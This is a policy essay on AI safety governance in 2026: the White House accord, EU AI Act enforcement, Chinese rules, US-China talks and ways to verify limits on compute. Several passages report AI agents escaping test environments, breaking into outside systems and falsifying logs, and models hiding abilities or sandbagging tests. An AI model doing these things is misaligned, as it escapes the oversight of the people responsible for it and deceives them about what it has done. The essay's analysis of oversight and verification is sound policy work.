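On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

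- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no penalties and no limits on speed. It also lets the companies choose their own auditors and testing methods (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

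As Gan expects, the accord will probably not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from hurrying as before. But its audits could reduce the risk. If they led every laboratory to double its safety research, or made that research 25% more productive, the risk in the model would fall by 7 to 9 percentage points. The real effect could be smaller, because the accord requires neither change, or larger, because the model leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a particular fault in time.

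Companies that hire their own auditors may prefer lenient ones, and the accord does not require companies to publish the results. But Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary promises can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never made them. A developer that skipped the audits might therefore find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

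The signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards. They could in principle use those meetings to agree on a slower pace, but competitors who jointly hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a law to limit how fast American laboratories develop AI. The law would apply equally to the companies that are racing hardest, and it would not need China's consent.

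### What the EU can enforce

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By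 late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The delay to the AI Act hardly affects the race, because the duties for the most capable models keep their original dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the delay postpones the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028.

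Access to the European market gives the Commission some power over how developers test their models. Companies usually build one model for the whole world, so a test done for Brussels can protect people elsewhere. The Commission has much less power over how fast companies develop their models. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion, which might persuade it to test more but not to give up a prize it thinks is worth trillions. Companies can also withhold models from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its multimodal Llama models, citing unpredictable regulation. And since the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, an American laboratory could keep its best model off that market and still use it for research in the US.

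Europe would find it hard to use ASML's lithography machines as leverage, although they seem to offer more of it. The Dutch government, not the Commission, licenses their export. It has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, so Europe can threaten China only with the loss of older machines and maintenance. Refusing to supply chipmakers in Taiwan or the United States would slow American AI too, but mostly over several years, and Washington could retaliate by withholding American parts. The EU could probably gain more by using ASML to win a say in an agreement than by trying to slow either country directly.

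### China's rules at home

Since 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The assessments mostly concern content, such as politically forbidden material and discrimination. The measures exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a laboratory's internal use of its best model.

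Later measures are broader but less specific. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthen its monitoring of AI risks but does not set a safety test for frontier models. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons, but it is not legally binding.

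Chinese developers have made promises much like those in the White House Accord. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed commitments on testing, safety teams and transparency in December 2024, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu still have not published full safety frameworks.

Beijing's policy of discouraging duplicative investment in AI may unintentionally reduce the reward for speed. If officials enforce it, fewer Chinese laboratories may compete for the same prize, and in Gan's model each laboratory then races less hard. However, Washington might find one large state-backed laboratory more alarming than several small ones and speed up in response.

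### Measures that help whatever rivals do

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as through cooperation. Protecting models from theft, funding safety research and reporting incidents would be useful even if China did nothing in return.

Someone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets its abilities without paying for the training and can remove its safeguards. The weights' size helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a company's controls on outgoing data limited an undetected thief to one megabit per second, copying the model would take about six months. These controls would not stop someone from stealing a research idea, which may fit in a short message. They are also useless for open-weight models, because developers lose control of weights once they publish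 them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

Better security against theft gives the leader a reason to hurry, because a lead is worth more when thieves can't erase it, but it also gives the leader less to fear from slowing down. The stronger argument for security is that it keeps powerful models away from criminals and careless rivals, however fast developers move.

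Governments can also fund safety research and share the results, even with rivals, because an AI catastrophe in one country could harm all of them. Laboratories may respond by racing faster, but in the cases Gan reports, the extra speed cancels only 26–34% of the benefit from more productive research.

Another objection is that safety research can itself speed up AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, in order to get AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down. The technique later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT, whose success drew much more money into AI.

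This is a serious objection to sharing methods that make AI more obedient or reliable, because such AI is also more useful for AI research. The objection is much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards against bioweapons and ways to catch an AI deceiving its developers. These add little to what a model can do, so governments could share them first.

Incident reports let developers learn from each other's mistakes. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. Suppose six companies use models with the same hidden fault, and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing it in time. If all six report what they find, each company's chance of a warning rises from 30% to 88%. Companies may still keep quiet for fear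 of lawsuits and bad publicity. American aviation has reduced this problem since the 1970s by giving pilots who report their own mistakes some protection from penalties, and AI regulators could do the same.

### Whether rules at home hand victory to a rival

According to Lawfare, the loudest public objection to the draft of Trump's June order was that it would slow American developers in the race with China. The signed version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Even so, Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the new limits on releases could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory.

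The delays so far have been short. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6's broad launch was delayed by about 12 days. A 90-day wait before every release could have used up nearly all of America's public lead of about three months, while a 30-day wait would use up about a third.

Even these comparisons overstate the setback, because a laboratory can keep training its next model while it waits. Some Chinese developers also seem to learn from the outputs of American models, so a later American release may slow them down too. Exports may suffer more lasting damage, because a foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has good reason to consider an open-weight Chinese model that nobody can switch off.

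There is less evidence about the cost of compliance. The tech trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what frontier safety rules cost. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's head argues that conflicting state laws are especially hard on small businesses. That is plausible for consumer rules, but the main duties in the frontier laws fall on very large developers.

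China's own experience also counts against the objection. Its companies have had to clear public AI services with the government for three years, and they are still only months behind the frontier. They might have done better without the reviews, but they have remained competitive.

The objection is much stronger against a real speed limit, which works by delaying development. In Gan's two-country example, the leader can tolerate a year-long pause, but the example assumes a six-month lead, about twice the present gap on public benchmarks. The United States could probably slow down on its own for a shorter period. It would need some assurance that China was slowing down too before it accepted a longer one.

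## Agreements between the blocs and how to check them

No agreement between the United States and China gives either the assurance it needs to slow down for long. In 2026 they agreed to discuss the dangers of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military operations. They did not limit what either side may build, and neither has published a way to check that the other keeps its word. A deal that slowed the race would need far more intrusive inspections than either government has accepted, and engineers have not yet built some of the tools those inspections would require.

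### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Officials under President Biden had met their Chinese counterparts once to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

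The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, and the White House says both leaders adopted the term. The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI". Neither side's text mentions limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

The two sides had set the next session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so it is unclear whether the session took place.

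Beijing seems to want more detailed rules than Washington does. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed common definitions of serious risk, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Bessent described a looser exchange of "best practices" for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

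Holding the AI talks within the trade talks gives them senior attention and a regular timetable, but also exposes them to trade disputes. The current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, and the United States and China are arguing about rare earths, as Sky News Arabia reports. Trump and Xi can address both subjects when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November is even less formal. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account says that AI must remain under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. TechRadar's *Trump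 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which actions count as "major".

These gaps matter because a human is still "involved" if an officer approves an operation in which a thousand drones then choose whom to kill. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI partly so that it can decide faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim has a reason to interpret "involved" loosely. Still, by Bessent's account, the understanding covers more than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which was only about nuclear weapons.

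### What an incident channel could do

A hotline could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a power company's network and think there is a 20% chance that Washington sent it. A call from Washington saying it was an accident would hardly reassure them, because an attacker would probably say the same. If an innocent government would always make that call and an attacker would make it 80% of the time, the officials should still put the chance of an attack at about 17%. If the caller also provides technical evidence that an attacker could fake only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%.

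The planned US-China channel for AI incidents needs technical staff who can exchange evidence, as well as a telephone. Even then, an American official could unknowingly pass on records that an AI had altered. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* repeats a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

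Governments also have to learn of an incident before they can report it. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. American reporting rules come from the states, and their deadlines, 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California, would be much too long in a crisis between nuclear powers. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries also have not said what counts as an incident.

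A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, sensibly urge the two governments to start talking regularly before a crisis.

### The UN, China's proposed body and Europe's seat

The EU is not part of the US–China dialogue. It participates in several wider forums, but none of them can limit the race.

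In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts, and a yearly dialogue on AI between governments. The panel is meant to summarise research without prescribing policy, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI. Panel members serve as individuals, so no bloc holds a seat. The EU can speak in the dialogue as an observer, while its 27 member states take part in their own right. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel's proposed members in February 2026.

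In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, which it described as open to all countries. The EU could seek a role, but it would have to decide whether to join an organisation that the United States, its main ally, is unlikely to enter. The EU and the United States already belong to an international network of AI safety institutes that does not include China.

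Washington and Beijing disagree about whether other countries should be involved. 玉渊谭天 wants more of them to have a say. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A broad body would be useful for spreading information and testing methods. But a limit on AGI agreed only by the US and China, which have nearly all the leading developers, would achieve most of what a global treaty could, at least until other countries caught up.

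### What different agreements would prevent

Proposals range from a telephone line to a worldwide ban, and they address different routes to catastrophe.

| Agreement | Route to catastrophe it could block | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | A war caused by mistaking an accident for an attack | Everything that leads up to the incident |
| Banned uses | Automated escalation, or bioweapons designed with AI | The development of AGI |
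| Shared safety standards | Cutting corners on testing and security | Speed, and systems that behave well only in tests |
| Cap on training | Loss of control after a large jump in capability | Better algorithms |
| Conditional pause | Loss of control during an intelligence explosion | Who decides that it is time to stop |
| Joint project | Cutting corners, or an attack by the side that is losing | Abuse of power by whoever runs the project |
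| Ban on superintelligence | Loss of control, or one country's domination of the rest | Secret projects, and harm from weaker AI |

Shared standards look like the most promising next step. In a Caixin column, Gilad Abiri proposes that the United States and China discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Some influential Chinese experts who oppose a slowdown might accept this. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong where they responded to essays Dario Amodei and Sam Altman published on 30 November. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee, said development mattered above all, but he would restrict systems that could exceed their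 design limits or change their own goals.

Gao's exception could lead to a conditional pause. Both countries would keep developing AI until an agreed warning sign appeared, such as AI that can do nearly all AI research, and would then stop. A government that thinks the warning sign is decades away gives up little by agreeing. It would be hard to establish that the sign had appeared, because progress is gradual and the developers hold most of the evidence. A company that wants to continue could define the threshold narrowly, or train its model to do badly on the test.

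A joint project would remove the fear of coming second, at least among the partners. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous atomic activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. A joint AGI project would raise the same question of who gives up what first. It would also put the most powerful AI in one place, so a fault or a coup there could be worse than in one laboratory among several.

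The most detailed proposal for a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. This leaves a wide safety margin, since 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

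The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which would make the limits easier to evade. This is probably its most controversial part, because it would outlaw the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. According to the proposal, the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. A few politicians do want something similar. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

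### When cheating does not pay

An agreement is stable only if a country that cheats gains less before it is caught than it loses afterwards. The loss might come from sanctions, from the rival resuming its own programme, or from sabotage of the secret project.

Suppose a country gains g for each month it cheats on an agreement, its rival has a chance q of noticing in any month, and the country loses L if caught. Catching the cheater takes 1/q months on average, so the country expects to lose more than it gains if g/q is less than L. If g is 1 and L is 20, the rival needs a better than 5% chance of noticing each month to make cheating a losing choice.

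AGI makes cheating harder to deter, because a cheater that finishes its project might escape punishment entirely. Suppose finishing is worth V to the cheater, and being caught before then means losing L. The table shows how large V can be before cheating becomes worthwhile.

| Months needed to finish | Monthly chance of detection | Chance of finishing undetected | Cheating does not pay if V is below |
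|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 7% | 14 × L |
| 6 | 20% | 26% | 2.8 × L |
| 6 | 40% | 5% | 20 × L |
| 3 | 20% | 51% | 0.95 × L |

In the last row, a government would cheat even if the prize were no larger than the punishment. An agreement is therefore much easier to enforce if it is made while both countries are far from AGI than if it is made when they are close. The table also suggests that a cap can help a great deal without preventing all cheating, if it forces a cheater to work with fewer chips and take a year instead of six months.

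False alarms could destroy an agreement that both sides are keeping. If each of two countries has a 1% chance every month of wrongly accusing the other, the chance of at least one false accusation over two years is 38%. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent commission in 1972 to resolve such disputes, and an AI agreement would need something similar.

### How inspectors could check

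Verification would start with counting chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. TSMC could report how many it produces. Europe could also play a useful role, since the Dutch company ASML services TSMC's lithography machines and could help estimate how many chips a factory can make.

The count would miss chips already in circulation, smuggled chips and unreported Chinese production. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as an H100 and inspectors missed just 1% of them, those 200,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

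The next step would be for each country to declare its large data centres and let inspectors visit them. A large undeclared centre would be hard to hide, because a site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, and satellites can see the construction, power lines and cooling equipment. But a developer could spread the work over many small sites, though it would go somewhat slower. Inspectors can also count the machines in a hall without learning what the machines are being used for.

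Inspectors would therefore have to check workloads, which is the hardest step. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

- Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
- The developer gives inspectors a record of the whole training run.
- Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check whether their snapshots fit the record.
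- They repeat short stretches of the training to make sure that the record is genuine.

Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. If a developer secretly used 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used for that run.

The method works only if the chips keep accurate records and the inspectors know which chips exist. It also suits an older style of AI development, because modern reinforcement learning uses a large share of its computing to have the model attempt tasks, which looks much like serving customers. A rule that covers only training could miss this work, but extending it to all computing would require inspectors to watch ordinary commercial use. Neither country would want to give foreigners access to its models' weights, so the checks would probably have to run on sealed equipment that both sides trust.

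Intelligence agencies could look for what the other steps miss by tracking electricity use, chip purchases and the movements of well-known researchers. They are less likely to notice a better algorithm, which can exist in a few people's heads. Breaking into a rival's data centre to monitor it may also look exactly like preparing to sabotage it.

Whistleblowers can reveal secret projects that satellites can't detect. If 500 people worked on a forbidden project and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it that year is 92%. With 50 people, it is only 22%. Whistleblowing will therefore become less reliable as AI takes over more of the research and projects need fewer people. It was never very reliable in dictatorships, where informants risk prison or worse.

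*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a cautiously optimistic review of these options. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three approaches that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It also warns that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested.

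Several layers together can be effective even if each is fairly weak. If each of the six layers independently had a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 95% of the time. But the three technical layers work only on chips that inspectors know about. At a hidden site, only the three layers that rely on people would work, and the chance of catching a violation would fall to 78%. It would be lower still if the same secrecy defeated all three, which seems likely.

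### Why a fixed cap on compute weakens

A limit on training compute is attractive because compute is easier to measure than capability, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, to hold capability at the level that 10^26 operations can achieve today, a cap would have to fall to 10^26/6^t operations after t years.

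| Years after the agreement | Cap needed | H100s that could reach it in 82 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 36,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. The 36,000 chips would need about 50 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. A thousand chips would need about 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary-looking commercial building. A lower cap would also affect more universities and small companies that pose no danger.

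The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's lower limit would have the same problem. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, 10^24 operations would be enough to reach the capability that takes 10^26 today after about 2.6 years. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training.

A cap on training compute at 10^26 FLOP would already come too late. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's abilities whether its developer has obeyed a cap.

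Compute limits can still be useful. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on the total compute a laboratory uses for research would slow algorithmic progress, whereas a limit on each training run would mostly encourage more efficient runs. If the research limit cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from sixfold to threefold, the cap after two years would need to be 1.1 × 10^25, about four times as high as in the table. The cap would still have to fall, and negotiators would have to agree on each reduction or on a formula for it. Testing what models can do would address the danger more directly, but a test can miss abilities that a developer or the model itself is hiding.

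### Missiles and germs

Nuclear arms control shows that bitter rivals can check each other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to verify their first limits on strategic weapons, agreed in 1972, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added on-site inspections. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

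These arrangements depended on political relations as well as technology. Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors have also missed work at undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while accepting regular international inspections of its declared nuclear material.

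The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The whistleblower calculation above implies that someone would have exposed the programme almost at once, so its assumption that each person decides independently is much too optimistic for a police state.

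In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose commercial and defence secrets. American and Chinese AI companies could make the same objections today.

AI resembles both nuclear and biological weapons. Inspectors can find and count large data centres, as they can missile silos. The work inside is more like biology, where the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. An agreement that only counts chips could become as ineffective as the Biological Weapons Convention if better algorithms made large data centres unnecessary. For now, frontier AI still needs a lot of hardware, which makes it easier to inspect than biological weapons.

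### The case against any deal

Sceptics can accept that racing is dangerous and still oppose an agreement. Like Aschenbrenner, they fear that a few months of secret work on AGI might decide who wins. If so, no realistic inspections would be good enough to keep a side that cheats from beating one that complies.

They also expect a deal to constrain democracies more than autocracies. American journalists, courts and employees would expose a secret American project, whereas the Chinese government could hide its own and punish anyone who talked. Their best evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme. An agreement might be worse than none if it led Americans to relax while China carried on. According to The Straits Times, Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using.

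Even an agreement that works would delay cures and economic growth. An authority that could inspect every large data centre and forbid some kinds of research would have enormous power, which a future government might abuse. Kratsios's rejection of "a globalist scheme of control" partly reflects this fear of concentrated power. If a nuclear state refused to shut down its project, enforcement could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

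Neither government seems to want a far-reaching agreement. Trump told the APEC summit that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* repeats a report that he said both leaders want regulations. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship can support. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

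This case is strongest against a complete ban or a long pause agreed at the last minute, when cheating would bring the most advantage and inspectors would have the least time. It is much weaker against hotlines, shared tests and limits on military uses, because China would gain little by secretly breaking these agreements and they would not change America's lead. China also has fewer advanced chips, so a secret project there would have to divert a larger share of them from other uses, which weakens the argument about asymmetry.

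The sceptics also need to compare an imperfect deal with the race they would have without one. An inspection system may have a one-in-four chance of missing a secret project, but without an agreement both countries can run such projects freely. A deal is the better option if each side can keep enough capacity in reserve to respond when it catches the other cheating, but the sceptics are right if a few months of undetected cheating would be decisive.

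Agreements between the blocs depend largely on verification tools that governments could start building now, without trusting each other or agreeing on any limit. For example, the United States and China could let each other's engineers try to defeat a sealed monitoring device on a small cluster of ordinary chips. They would lose little if the device failed, and if it worked, a future president who became frightened of the race would have a way to check a limit on AI development, which does not exist today.
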